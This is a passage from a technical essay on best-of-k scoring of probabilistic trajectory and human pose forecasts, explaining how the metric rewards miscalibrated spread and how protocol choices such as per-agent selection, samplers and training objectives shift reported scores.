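The proof divides the line into small bins and treats the forecast as flat within each one. It computes the expected distance to the nearest sample in the same bin, ignoring samples in other bins, and then uses a Lagrange multiplier to find the best allocation of a fixed number of samples. The theorem assumes that the true density is differentiable and is zero outside a bounded range. It also assumes that k is "big enough", which is the demanding condition because the argument only works if every bin that matters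 contains many samples. With k = 20, most of those bins would be empty.

This result applies to the junction because cars that take the same route don't all stop at the same point, so each route has a cluster of outcomes. If the cars on each route end up evenly spread along one metre of road, the best probability of a right turn at k = 20 is about 0.68 instead of 0.53, because extra samples on the busy route now reduce the error there. As k grows, the best probability approaches 0.75, a ratio of 3 to 1, where 3 is the square root of the true ratio of 9.

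In the simplest of several tests of the theorem, Thiede and Brahma drew 50,000 outcomes from a standard normal distribution and scored forecasts made by raising its density to various powers, with 256 samples each. The error was lowest at a power of 0.5, to within the precision of their search.

That shows where the minimum is, but a network might not reach it in training, so they trained a small network to minimise the distance between the observed outcome and the closest of 128 samples. In their data, each input has two clusters of possible outcomes. At first training got stuck, and the network predicted the outer clusters badly. Training worked only when they started with few samples and gradually raised the number. The learned distribution was visibly too wide. Squaring its density, which should undo a square root, reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how different two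 distributions are) between it and the true distribution from 0.128 to 0.019.

They then did the same with recorded traffic from the I-80 highway in California. The true distribution is unknown there, so they looked for the power that made the recorded positions most probable under the adjusted forecast. For the three time steps they predicted, covering 4.8 seconds, the best powers were 1.88, 2.12 and 2.12, and the best single power for all three was 2.00. These results closely match the theory, but the forecast could also be too wide for other reasons, such as the network's size (128 units per layer) or the amount of training data (45 minutes of traffic).

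The pedestrian results are less clear. For Social GAN on one of the crowd scenes, the best powers for sharpening the forecast were 2.50 and 1.63 at the first two time steps. From the third step on, sharpening made the forecast worse, and the same was true on harder scenes. Thiede and Brahma think that too many of the true positions fell where Social GAN gave a low probability. Social GAN also has a second training objective that pulls its forecast towards the true distribution, so these results don't isolate the effect of the best-of-k objective.

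### More dimensions and other distances

The argument extends easily to outcomes with d dimensions. The k samples near y now have a density of k·p(y) per unit of volume, so the nearest is at a distance of order (k·p(y))^(−1/d). Suppose also that the score uses the distance raised to a power r, with r = 1 for plain distance and r = 2 for squared distance. Then

$$E_k \approx C\,k^{-r/d}\int q(y)\,p(y)^{-r/d}\,dy$$

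where C is a constant. Moving a little probability to y now pays at a rate proportional to q(y)·p(y)^(−r/d − 1). Setting this equal everywhere gives

$$p(y) \;\propto\; q(y)^{\,d/(d+r)}$$

The square root appears whenever d = r, as with plain distance on a line (d = r = 1) or squared distance on a flat surface (d = r = 2). Thiede and Brahma say at the end of their proof that their result holds in any dimension as long as the expected nearest distance shrinks like 1/N. With plain distance, this condition fails in every dimension above one.

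| Dimensions | Exponent, plain distance | Exponent, squared distance | Width of the winning forecast for a normal truth, squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.73 times the truth |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.41 times |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 1.10 times |
| 45 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.02 times |

An exponent of 1 would be an honest forecast, so with unlimited samples the distortion fades as the number of dimensions grows.

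Mathematicians found this exponent in work on vector quantization, long before anyone scored trajectory models with it. Vector quantization represents a distribution by n points, chosen to make the average distance from a random outcome to its nearest point as small as possible. Zador's theorem describes how fast that error falls as n grows. *Quadratic optimal functional quantization of stochastic processes and numerical applications* (2007) credits Zador with the first statement, for distributions confined to a bounded region, and notes that the first rigorous proof came later and relied on randomly placed points. *The local quantization behavior of absolutely continuous probabilities* (Graf, Luschgy and Pagès, 2010) discusses a related result on where the best points go, which it calls the empirical measure theorem. As n grows, the share of the points in each region converges to the share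 given by a fixed "point density". For squared distance, this density is proportional to the true density to the power d/(d + 2), according to *Distribution Preserving Multiple Hypotheses Prediction for Uncertainty Modeling* (Leemann, Sackmann and colleagues, 2021), which cites a book by Graf and Luschgy. This is the formula above with r = 2.

Unlike best-of-k sampling, quantization places its points deliberately. *Quantizing Multiple Sources to a Common Cluster Center* (2020) explains that the best local arrangement in two dimensions is a hexagonal lattice. Best-of-k samples land at random, with clumps and gaps, which makes the constant C larger but doesn't change the power of k·p(y), so the exponent stays the same. *Constructive quantization* (2011) discusses a theorem, also from the book by Graf and Luschgy, on the error when the points are independent draws from the true distribution.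 This error is exactly the best-of-k score of a perfect forecaster, and the theorem gives the condition under which it follows the growth law.

The formula also suggests repairing the score by using the logarithm of the distance, which is the limiting case as r approaches 0 and the exponent d/(d + r) approaches 1. For large k, the average log distance to the nearest sample is a constant minus 1/d times the average of log p(y). Minimising it therefore maximises the average log probability of the outcomes, and the best forecast for that is the true distribution.

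Leemann and colleagues trained networks that output a fixed set of guesses in this way. One task was to predict a driver's next steering angle and acceleration from about three million recorded situations, with 100 guesses per situation. When they turned the guesses into a smooth density and computed the average negative log probability of the test data (lower is better), the log distance scored −1.33 and the squared distance −0.73. The guarantee requires many samples, so it doesn't apply at k = 5.

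### Few samples in many dimensions

The results with exponents assume that k is large enough for samples to land close to the reference. Twenty samples may be enough in one dimension, but no practical number is enough in 45 dimensions, where the effect reverses.

Let the true outcomes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, and let the forecast have the right centre and a standard deviation of s. The squared distance from a sample to the reference averages d(σ² + s²), so spreading the samples costs ds². In return, the distances vary from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 2sσ√d when s is small. The closest of k samples is below the average by about m_k of these standard deviations, where m_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution (1.54 for k = 10, 2.75 for k = 200 and 3.44 for k = 2,000). So

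$$E_k \approx d(\sigma^2 + s^2) - 2\,m_k\,s\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$$

and the best spread is

$$\frac{s}{\sigma} \approx \frac{m_k}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The penalty for spread grows with d, but the benefit grows only with the square root of d. In many dimensions, a random step away from the centre almost always goes in the wrong direction, and finding one that goes the right way takes a huge number of samples. The best-scoring forecast therefore stays near the centre. For d = 45 and k = 200, the formula gives a spread 0.41 times the true one.

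A finer version of the same approximation shows how much worse the true distribution scores. At d = 45 and k = 200, with squared distances measured in units of σ², the best-scoring forecast scores about 38, 200 copies of the centre score 45, and 200 samples from the true distribution score about 51. So even with 200 samples, the true distribution loses to a deterministic predictor that always guesses the mean. At the junction, by contrast, 20 samples were more than enough for the true distribution to win.

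Zhou and colleagues computed the one-dimensional case for squared distance, and the two sets of results fit together as follows.

| Dimensions | k | Winning spread relative to the truth | Limit for unlimited k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.55 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.95 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 20 | 1.275 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.325 | 1.73 |
| 45 | 200 | about 0.4 | 1.02 |
| 1,200 | 2,000 | about 0.1 | 1.0008 |

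The last two rows use the formula for s/σ. Even in one dimension, the winning forecast is too narrow at k = 2, slightly too narrow at k = 5, and too wide by k = 20. The winning spread approaches its limit slowly. Zhou and colleagues found it within 0.001 of the limit at k = 10,000 to 100,000. In 45 dimensions, the winning spread would need many billions of samples to get near the true one.

For the car-following simulators that Zhou and colleagues study, d is around 1,000 and k is a few hundred to a few thousand. They describe the bias in the limit of unlimited k as negligible there, since it is below 0.1%. However, the best-scoring spread still depends on k. With 1,200 dimensions, it grew by more than 130% as k rose from 10 to 2,000, roughly in line with the square root of log k. They also generated data from a simulator with a known noise intensity of 0.47 and estimated that intensity by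 keeping the closest of 500 runs. The median estimate was 0.185, while an exact likelihood calculation recovered 0.468.

In ten dimensions, the best power should be 0.91 with unlimited samples. With few samples it should be above 1, because the best-scoring forecast should be narrower than the truth. Thiede and Brahma repeated their search for the best power in ten dimensions and instead found a value close to 0.5 even for small k, from which they concluded that best-of-k prefers wide forecasts in higher dimensions. Their ten-dimensional figure is probably an error, although its source is unclear.

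In simulations with very few dimensions, forecasts that are too narrow do score worse than the correct one. Shahroudi and Kull, in *Distribution-aware Evaluation of Multimodal Trajectory Predictions with Energy Score*, simulated short paths of three random steps along a line. When they scored the closest of 50 samples, the error at the end of the path was 0.020 for the correct forecast and 0.029 for one with too little variance. They also shifted the centre of each step, which had a standard deviation of 0.2, by up to 0.045. Scoring the closest of 500 samples did not reliably identify the correct centre, but scores that used more of the samples did. This makes sense because 500 samples cover such a short path so densely that a small shift barely changes the distance to the nearest one.

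### The pose study

The best evidence for the high-dimensional effect on real data comes from human pose estimation, where a model infers the 3D positions of a person's joints from a 2D photograph. Because depth is ambiguous and limbs hide one another, researchers have models propose many 3D poses and report minMPJPE, the average joint error of the closest one. *Multi-Hypothesis 3D Human Pose Estimation Metrics Favor Miscalibrated Distributions* (Pierzchlewicz, Cotton and colleagues, 2022) examines which predictions this score rewards, first in simulation and then with a real network.

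In the simulation, the true distribution was normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every dimension. The forecast had the correct mean, and its spread was chosen to minimize best-of-N error for a range of dimensions and sample counts. With few samples, the best forecast stayed close to the mean. Its spread grew with more samples, eventually exceeding the true value, and shrank with more dimensions. At 45 dimensions and 200 samples, the simulation's equivalent of the pose problem, the best forecast was overconfident, meaning narrower than the true distribution. It had a better minMPJPE than the true distribution but a worse likelihood.

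For the real test they took an established network that predicts one pose per image and kept its weights fixed. They generated 200 poses by adding normal noise to its output, with the same noise levels for every image. The noise model had only 15 parameters, compared with 4.3 million in the network. They set these parameters once to minimise the best-of-200 error and once to maximise the likelihood of the true poses. The data were from Human3.6M, a collection of recordings of professional actors with motion-capture measurements of their joints.

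Calibration is the agreement between a model's probabilities and what happens. To check it, the 200 predictions for each joint are ranked by their distance from their median. For a well-calibrated model, the true joint lies within the region covered by the nearest 50% of predictions in 50% of cases, the nearest 90% in 90% of cases, and so on. The calibration error is the average gap between these expected shares and the observed ones. It is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and about 0.5 for a forecast with no spread, because the true joint then always lies outside the region.

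| Forecast | Best-of-200 error (mm) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone (one pose) | 62.9 | – |
| Network with noise tuned for likelihood | 60.1 | 0.07 |
| Network with noise tuned for best of 200 | 54.8 | 0.42 |

The two noisy forecasts have the same centre for every image and differ only in 15 numbers, and neither contains more information about any particular pose. Tuning those numbers for the score improved it by 5.3 millimetres and brought the calibration error close to that of a forecast with no spread. A reader of the usual results table would still take the third row for a better model. Papers have claimed progress on smaller differences. For example, two leading models, from 2019 and 2021, had errors of 46.7 and 44.3 millimetres, with calibration errors of 0.36 and 0.18.

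The comparison also shows that a model can have both a good score and good calibration. The 2021 model beats the noise tuned for best-of-200 on both. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues trained their own model for likelihood, and it had an error of 57.5 millimetres and a calibration error of 0.08. When they added a small penalty on the distance between the true pose and the model's central prediction, the error fell to 53.0 millimetres and calibration did not get worse. A more accurate central prediction is a real improvement, and it also lowers minMPJPE.

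When they made that model about ten times larger, the error fell again, to 48.5 millimetres, but the calibration error rose to 0.23. The score alone could not have shown that one of the two improvements came with worse calibration. On joints hidden from the camera, where the uncertainty is greatest, all their versions beat the 2021 model on both measures (39.9 to 47.0 millimetres against 51.1). So the overconfidence did not help even in the cases that multiple predictions were meant for.

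### How much spread the score rewards

With plain random samples, best-of-k scoring rewards a particular amount of spread, which depends on k, the number of dimensions and the distance measure. That amount can be smaller or larger than the true spread, so the common description of the score as a reward for diversity is only partly right. Shahroudi and colleagues likewise conclude that the best-scoring forecast may be too sharp or not sharp enough, depending on k and dimension.

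Too much spread always worsens the score. At the junction with k = 6, the model that reverses the two probabilities misses 48% of the time. For a one-dimensional normal truth with squared distance and very large k, a forecast five times as wide as the truth has five times the error of the best forecast, which is 1.73 times as wide as the truth. When the outcome has many dimensions and k is a few hundred or less, the score starts to worsen well before the forecast is as wide as the truth, so a model that reports its full uncertainty scores worse than one that leaves most of it out.

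## Choices in the protocol that change the score

The results so far assume that an evaluator draws k independent outputs for each input and picks one winner. Published evaluations often use other procedures, sometimes undisclosed, which can change the same model's score by a third or more.

### One winner, or one for each part

A forecast of a street scene covers several people, and the evaluator has to decide whether to pick the best sample for the whole scene or for each person separately. Suppose two friends leave a building together and always turn the same way, left or right, and the two routes end 10 metres apart. A model draws two samples. In one, the first friend turns left and the second turns right, and in the other they swap. If the evaluator picks the best sample for each friend separately, the error is zero whichever way they go, because each friend's true route is in one of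 the samples. If the evaluator picks the best sample for the pair, the error averages 5 metres per person, because both samples send one friend the wrong way.

Picking separately amounts to stitching new scenes together from pieces of different samples. Two samples of two people give four combinations, and these include the two in which the friends stay together, which the model never predicted. In general, k samples of m parts give k^m combinations. Write $e_{ij}$ for the error of sample j on part i. When the total error is a sum over the parts, picking separately gives exactly the best of all the combinations:

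$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_{j} e_{ij} \;=\; \min_{j_1,\dots,j_m}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m} e_{i j_i}$$

If an evaluator picks the best sample separately for each pedestrian, 20 samples of a scene with six pedestrians can be combined into 20⁶ = 64 million scenes. Similarly, picking the best of 100 samples separately for each of ten video frames means searching 100¹⁰ combinations, and the assembled video may jump from one future to another between frames.

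Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Metrics Matter*, scored seven published pedestrian models both ways, with 20 samples each. The only difference between the two scores is whether the evaluator averages over people before or after taking the minimum. These are the average errors over the five standard crowd scenes:

| Model | Best sample for each person (m) | Best sample for the whole scene (m) |
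|---|---|---|
| MemoNet | 0.219 | 0.428 |
| AgentFormer | 0.233 | 0.384 |
| Y-Net | 0.257 | 0.475 |
| View Vertically | 0.267 | 0.408 |
| PECNet | 0.302 | 0.471 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.316 | 0.445 |
| Social GAN | 0.528 | 0.589 |

Most of the errors are between 1.4 and 2 times as high when one sample is chosen for the whole scene instead of one for each person, and the models' ranking changes. MemoNet falls from first to third and Y-Net from third to sixth. The increase is larger in more crowded scenes. AgentFormer's error rises from 0.451 to 0.482 metres in a scene that averages 1.4 people per sequence, and from 0.254 to 0.622 metres in one that averages 25.7. Social GAN's error rises the least overall, which fits the earlier finding that its samples hardly differ, since mixing near-identical samples gains almost nothing.

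Even a perfect model would show this gap, so it only partly supports the conclusion of Weng and colleagues that per-person scores overstate how well models forecast. In the earlier example with an outcome spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perfect model has an error of 0.025 at k = 20. If a scene contains two such people who move independently, choosing the single best sample for both raises the error to about 0.07 per person, although the model still has the distribution exactly right. With a large enough crowd of independent people, the best of 20 scenes would be barely better than a random one.

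Collisions are better evidence that the models handle interactions badly. In AgentFormer's forecasts, an average of 6.3% of pedestrians collide with another predicted pedestrian, compared with 0.5% in the recordings. When Weng and colleagues added a whole-scene term to AgentFormer's training, collisions fell to 5.3% and the whole-scene error fell from 0.384 to 0.357 metres. But the per-person error rose from 0.233 to 0.245 metres, so the model would have scored worse on the usual benchmark.

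### One winner for all metrics, or one for each

Similarly, the two definitions of minADE described earlier differ in whether it comes from the path with the lowest average error or from the path with the nearest endpoint, which also supplies minFDE. Suppose one sampled path is off by 1.0 metre on average and 3.0 metres at its end, and another is off by 1.4 metres on average and 1.0 metre at its end. Choosing the best path separately for each metric gives a minADE and a minFDE of 1.0 metre, although neither path has both errors. If the path with the nearest endpoint supplies both numbers, minADE is 1.4 metres.

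*Imagining The Road Ahead* (Ścibior, Lioutas and colleagues, 2021) presents ITRA, a driving model that simulates all the vehicles in a scene together, so each sample is a whole scene. The evaluation nevertheless picks the best of six samples separately for each vehicle and each metric. Scored this way, ITRA has a minADE of 0.17 metres and a minFDE of 0.49 metres. ReCoG, a deterministic model, scored 0.19 and 0.65 with effectively one sample. Choosing the best of six samples in this way could easily account for ITRA's two-centimetre lead in minADE. The other models' scores come from their own papers, which may have picked the best sample differently.

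Other benchmarks take both scores from a single path. *LANet* (Rahman, Choi and Min, 2025) reports that on Argoverse 2, a large driving dataset, both minADE and minFDE come from the path with the lowest endpoint error. A minADE computed that way isn't comparable with one computed in ITRA's way, even at the same k.

### How the k outputs are made

Independent draws cover a set of possibilities inefficiently because they leave gaps. If an evaluator divides the interval in the uniform example into 20 equal slices and puts one sample in the middle of each, the expected error is 0.0125. Independent draws from the same forecast distribution reach that error only at k = 40.

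Bae, Park and Jeon (2022), in *Non-Probability Sampling Network for Stochastic Human Trajectory Prediction*, tested two alternatives to random sampling in existing pedestrian models, which turn a list of random numbers into a path. The first was a Sobol sequence, whose numbers fill a space more evenly than random ones. The second was a small network, with about 5,000 parameters, that uses people's past movements to choose the 20 lists of numbers. They trained the network on the error of the closest path, which is what the benchmark measures, with an extra term that pushes the samples apart.

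| Model | Random numbers per sample | Independent draws | Sobol sequence | Learned sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGCN | 2 | 0.352 | 0.291 | 0.213 |
| Trajectron++ | 25 | 0.305 | 0.297 | 0.258 |
| PECNet | 16 | 0.321 | 0.312 | 0.279 |
| Social GAN | 8 | 0.530 | 0.526 | 0.501 |

The figures are best-of-20 average errors in metres over the five crowd scenes. SGCN has a higher error than Trajectron++ and PECNet with independent draws and a lower error than both with the Sobol sequence, before any learned sampling is added. Twenty points can cover two dimensions fairly evenly but not 25 dimensions, so models that take many random numbers gain much less from the Sobol sequence. Bae and colleagues also found that its advantage shrinks as the number of samples grows.

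Clustering samples before submitting them can also change the score. *From Goals, Waypoints & Paths To Long Term Human Trajectory Forecasting* (2020) introduced a "test-time sampling trick" for Y-Net, a model that predicts a probability map of where a person is heading. The method draws many goals from the map, groups them into k − 1 clusters, and submits the cluster centres plus one central estimate. The number of clusters depends on the benchmark's k, so the outputs change when k changes. Each person's goals are clustered separately, so one person's seventh sample has no link to a neighbour's seventh sample. This may be part of the reason Y-Net drops so far when the evaluator picks the best sample for a whole scene instead of for each person.

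### A new sampler on an unchanged model

*Likelihood-Based Diverse Sampling for Trajectory Forecasting* (Ma, Inala and colleagues, 2020) kept a trained model fixed and changed only how paths were drawn from it. The model was a normalizing flow, which turns random numbers into a path through reversible steps, so it can compute the probability density of any path. The paper's method, LDS, trains a small network to output all k paths at once. Its objective, which does not use the true futures, rewards paths that the flow model considers likely and a large distance between the two closest endpoints in the set.

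On nuScenes, a dataset of urban driving, replacing independent samples with LDS lowered the best-of-5 average error from 2.86 to 2.06 metres and the best-of-10 error from 2.19 to 1.66. With one sample, the flow model had a lower error than three specialised forecasting models (4.01 metres against 4.68 to 5.05). With five independent samples it did worse than all three, but with LDS it did better than them again. Removing either term from the LDS objective raised the best-of-5 error far above that of independent samples, to 5.95 metres without the distance term and 8.06 without the likelihood term.

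LDS cut the error by a third on Forking Paths, a simulated dataset in which several people each steered the same pedestrian from the same starting point. The evaluator can check a set of 20 paths against several true futures there, so the gain isn't only an artefact of having one reference.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the method with a junction that has the same 90/10 split as the earlier example. One hundred independent draws from their flow model contained no straight path, while LDS found both routes with two samples. They blame independent sampling, but the flow model must have given the straight path far less than 10%, because a model with the right probabilities would miss it in 100 draws only about once in 38,000 attempts. LDS hid that error as well as the inefficiency of random draws.

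The share of independent draws that turn right estimates the probability of a right turn. Two designed paths, one for each route, don't provide this estimate, so a planner that needs the probability of each route would have to get it from another source.

### Choosing paths to minimise expected error

A designed set can also come from many models at once. Distelzweig, Kosman and colleagues (2024), in *Motion Forecasting via Model-Based Risk Minimization*, trained twelve networks of three different designs on nuScenes, each of which outputs ten paths with a stated probability for each. They pretended that the true path was one of these 120 proposals, weighted by the stated probabilities, and adjusted k new paths step by step until the expected minADE was as low as possible. They then compared this with simpler ways of getting k paths from the same proposals:

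| How the k paths are picked | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring stated probabilities | 5.16 | 1.79 | 1.22 |
| At random, in proportion to stated probabilities | 3.30 | 1.70 | 1.26 |
| The k with the highest stated probabilities | 3.31 | 1.73 | 1.34 |
| One from each of k clusters | 3.26 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| Clusters started from likely paths that are far apart | 2.81 | 1.18 | 0.93 |
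| Minimising the expected error | 2.81 | 1.18 | 0.89 |

The errors are minADE in metres. At k = 5, the worst method's error is 52% higher than the best's, even though both use identical proposals. Picking the most probable paths works poorly for k above one, and at k = 10 it is worse than ignoring the probabilities. Its error also rose as Distelzweig and colleagues added proposals, while the error of their own method fell. They suggest two causes. If every network gives the highest probability to continuing straight at the same speed, the top few picks are copies of that path. A network with high uncertainty spreads its probability over many paths, so its paths are seldom picked.

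The best single network had a best-of-5 error of 1.28, lower than the 1.73 for the top picks from all twelve networks. A reader who saw only that comparison would conclude that combining models doesn't help.

### Scores that go beyond the closest path

The scores described so far ignore the probabilities that a model attaches to its outputs, so they don't penalize a forecaster for submitting a path to which it assigns almost no probability. Driving benchmarks add other metrics, some of which use these probabilities.

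**Miss rate** is the share of cases in which none of the k paths ends close enough to the true endpoint. Argoverse uses a threshold of 2 metres. According to Wang and colleagues, Waymo's threshold varies with the direction of the error, the vehicle's initial speed and the time step. Counting misses keeps a few enormous errors from dominating the average and helps show whether the set covers the outcome. It ignores differences in error within the threshold and, like minFDE, uses no probabilities and improves with every extra sample. Finet and colleagues use the same name for the share of all predicted positions, across all samples and time steps, that fall outside the threshold. Their version doesn't take the minimum over samples, so extra samples do not improve it on average.

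**Brier-minFDE** adds a penalty of (1 − p)² to the endpoint error of the closest path, where p is the probability the model gave that path. A model is therefore penalized more when the closest path is one it considered unlikely. On the Argoverse 2 leaderboard, where k = 6, the average penalty is Brier-minFDE minus minFDE. It ranges from 0.53 to 0.65 for the nine entries that Rahman and colleagues list, and is 0.62 for their own model. A model that gave each of its six paths a probability of 1/6 would have a penalty of (5/6)² = 0.69, so most of these models gain little from ranking their paths. Part of the reason may be that several of the six paths lie close together on the main route, so even a well-informed model has to split its probability between them.

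The penalty also fails to reward honest probabilities when there are more than two routes. If cars take route j with probability $q_j$ and the model gives it $p_j$, the expected penalty is

$$\sum_j q_j\,(1-p_j)^2$$

This equals the chance that two random draws from the stated probabilities both miss the route taken. As in the earlier three-route example, a model therefore gets the lowest penalty by giving the rarest route no probability. The full Brier score, an old measure for probability forecasts, also adds the squares of the probabilities given to the other routes, which removes the distortion.

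Wang and colleagues describe a variant, p-minFDE, that adds −log p instead. Without a cap, this penalty would be lowest on average when a model states the true probabilities. But it is capped at its value for a low probability such as 0.05, so a model can again score better by misstating the probabilities. In the three-route example, the expected penalty is 0.90 for the true probabilities and 0.87 for a model that drops the rarest route.

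**Mean average precision** (mAP), which Waymo's benchmark uses, comes from object detection. For each vehicle, the evaluator counts one hit, the path with the highest stated probability among those within the miss threshold, and treats every other path as a false alarm. Lowering the cut-off for stated probability adds hits and false alarms, and average precision is the area under the resulting curve of precision (the share of paths that are hits) against recall (the share of vehicles with a hit). The evaluator computes this separately for eight kinds of true movement, such as left turns, U-turns and standing still, and averages the results. A variant called soft mAP ignores extra matching paths instead of counting them as false alarms.

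mAP makes a model pay for guesses that it ranks too high, and the separate categories stop straight driving from swamping everything else. Because only the order of the stated probabilities matters, 51% and 99% are equivalent if they give the same ranking. The categories also hide how common each movement is. If a test set consisted only of the 90/10 junction, a model that submits both routes and ranks the right turn first would have an average precision of 1 on the turning cars and 0.5 on the others, for a mAP of 0.75. A model that ranks going straight first would have 0.5 and 1, and the same mAP.

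### What a user can pick

Without the reference, a user can still pick the path with the highest stated probability. Distelzweig and colleagues ran the three designs individually. The top-ranked path from LAformer, the strongest at this task, was off by 3.07 metres on average, while the closest of its ten paths was off by 0.95 metres. The same two errors were 3.17 and 0.96 metres for the second design, and 3.56 and 1.17 metres for the third. In each case, picking the closest path, which requires the reference, cuts the error to about a third of the top-ranked path's error. This is a larger reduction than the one in DESIRE's results.

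Stated probabilities are still useful for picking one path. In the comparison of the 120 proposals, the most probable path had an error of 3.31 metres, against 5.16 metres for a proposal picked at random. A planner that can respond to several paths also benefits from a varied set, and ranking by probability alone is a bad way to choose that set, as the errors at k = 10 showed.

Many generative models give samples without probabilities. A user can group many independent draws and count the draws in each group, so that 90 right turns in 100 draws become a 90% forecast. For flow models, Ma and colleagues suggest generating more paths than needed and discarding the least likely ones. With either method, the selection can be final before an evaluator scores it against the reference.

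### What a paper has to state

A best-of-k number is reproducible only if the paper states the following:

- **The value of k, and how many outputs the model learned to give.** Distelzweig and colleagues trained LAformer to output ten paths and measured an error of 1.51 metres for its top five. The published figure, 1.19, came from a version trained to output five.
- **The unit of selection.** The paper should say whether the winner is a person, a scene, a frame or a clip, and whether each metric has its own winner.
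- **The distance.** Wang and colleagues define the average error as the mean of the distances at each time step. The formula printed in the ITRA paper takes the square root of the mean squared distance, which is never lower and usually higher. Miss thresholds belong here too.
- **The sampler.** This includes the number of draws before any clustering, and whether the sampler learned from true futures.
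- **The number of repetitions.** Bae and colleagues ran each evaluation 100 times and averaged the results, because random draws make a single run noisy.
- **The data and inputs.** Weng and colleagues had to retrain View Vertically because its published results used a different frame rate on one scene and a different split of another. They also retrained Y-Net without the map of the scene, so that every model had the same information.

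Reported scores for Trajectron++ vary widely. *Unsupervised Sampling Promoting for Stochastic Human Trajectory Prediction* (2023) lists its best-of-20 average error on the five crowd scenes as 0.21 metres, and as 0.28 for an updated version of the model. Bae and colleagues measured 0.305, and Weng and colleagues measured 0.316 after correcting a bug that had let the original code use information it shouldn't have had. The 2023 paper's improved sampler lowered each of its two figures by 0.03 metres, less than half the difference between them.

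## Comparing models trained with different objectives

Two papers can use the same k, distance and sampler and still report scores that are hard to compare if their models were trained with different objectives. A training objective is the quantity a model learns to minimise, and each objective has its own ideal predictive distribution. Some of these distributions get better best-of-k scores than others, so part of the difference between two scores may come from the objectives rather than from how much the models have learned.

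### What each objective produces

The ideal prediction under squared error is the average outcome, and under absolute error it is the median. At the junction, squared error gives the averaged path and absolute error gives a right turn every time. The best-of-k curve is flat in both cases because every sample is the same.

Likelihood training adjusts a model to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. Averaged over many recordings, the true distribution scores best, so an ideal model would predict it. That model's best-of-k error starts high and keeps falling as k grows. A network too simple to fit the data tends to spread its forecast too widely, because the loss is very large whenever the model gives a recorded outcome almost no probability.

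Many networks cannot compute this probability, so variational training maximises a lower bound on it instead. During training, a second network summarises the true future as a random code, from which the model reconstructs that future. At test time the model draws the code at random. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Stochastic Adversarial Video Prediction* that such video models still compare images pixel by pixel, so they average over whatever the code fails to capture. Their samples differ, which makes the curve fall, but each sample may be partly blurred.

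Adversarial training adds a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated outputs from real ones, and trains the model to fool it. In theory, a model can fool a perfect discriminator only by matching the true distribution. In practice, these models often suffer from mode collapse, producing a few kinds of convincing output and missing the rest of the distribution. Their best-of-k scores then level off at small k because the samples resemble one another.

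Diffusion and flow-matching models also train with squared error, but they generate an outcome in many small steps. Training mixes random noise into a recorded outcome, and the network learns to estimate the noise, or the direction that leads from noise to data. The best estimate is an average over all the outcomes that could have produced the noisy version. To generate a sample, the model starts from pure noise and makes a new estimate at each step. At the junction, the early steps point somewhere between the two routes, and the later ones move the sample towards whichever route it has drifted towards. With an ideal network, 90% of samples end on the right turn, so the expected curve is the same as for likelihood.

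Proper scores can also serve as training objectives. The energy score is the average distance from the samples to the reference, minus half the average distance between samples. Every sample therefore affects the loss, and identical samples lose the benefit of the second term. *Improved probabilistic regression using diffusion models* (2025) reports that, on two tasks that involve predicting solutions to differential equations, energy-score training gave significantly better results on every metric than likelihood training of the same kind of model. The true distribution minimizes both losses in expectation, so they presumably differ in how they affect a network that doesn't match it.

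The best-of-k training loss corrects only the closest of several outputs. If the outputs are random draws, the loss is minimized by the distribution with the best best-of-k score. With six draws at the junction, that distribution gives a right turn a 61% probability. The table gives the expected error in metres at the junction for a model that reaches the optimum of each objective. The adversarial row instead shows a collapsed model, which goes straight in one sample out of 1,000.

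| Objective | What the model predicts | k = 1 | k = 6 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | One path between the routes | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Absolute error | Always a right turn | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Likelihood, diffusion, flow matching, proper scores | 90% right, 10% straight | 3.6 | 1.06 | 0.24 |
| Adversarial (collapsed) | 99.9% right, 0.1% straight | 2.02 | 1.99 | 1.96 |
| Best-of-6 training loss | 61% right, 39% straight | 8.3 | 0.17 | 0.0001 |

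The model trained with the best-of-6 loss is the worst of the five at k = 1 and the best at k = 6, and its probabilities are wrong in both cases.

### The best-of-k training loss and its repairs

Some networks give a fixed set of K outputs instead of random draws, and researchers usually call their loss winner-takes-all. *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators* (Letzelter, Perera and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal outputs for squared error, where each output is the average of all the outcomes closer to it than to any other output. With two outputs at the junction, one matches each route and the error is zero. But the loss doesn't depend on how often each output wins. Unless the model learns probabilities separately, its two outputs count as equally likely, although only 10% of cars go straight.

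Training an ensemble with a best-of-k loss causes trouble for a user who needs one answer. *Confident Multiple Choice Learning* (2017) describes five image classifiers trained this way. One recognised 93.6% of the aeroplanes and the other four recognised none, whereas five classifiers trained independently each recognised about 86%. Each network in the ensemble was also overconfident about the kinds of image it had not learned, so the confidence scores did not reliably show which network to use.

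The loss is also hard to optimise. An output that starts far from every recorded outcome is never the closest, so training never corrects it. *Resilient Multiple Choice Learning* (2023) uses the term hypothesis collapse for cases where training selects only one or a few of the outputs.

One repair is to have the network also learn a score for each output, which estimates how often that output will be the closest. At the junction the scores would be 0.9 and 0.1. The scores don't describe how outcomes vary around each output, as Letzelter and colleagues show with an example in which a single output represents a whole narrow cluster. They place a smooth bump of probability on each output, cut it off where the next output's region begins, and scale it to match the learned score. They prove that the result approaches the true distribution as the number of outputs grows. The repair does not move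 the outputs, so a best-of-K score over the full set stays the same. The improvement appears only in measures that use probabilities, such as likelihood.

Annealing addresses collapse. Xu, Letzelter and colleagues (2024), in *Annealed Winner-Takes-All for Motion Forecasting*, give every output a share of the correction, according to its error and a "temperature" T:

$$q_j = \frac{\exp(-\ell_j/T)}{\sum_s \exp(-\ell_s/T)}$$

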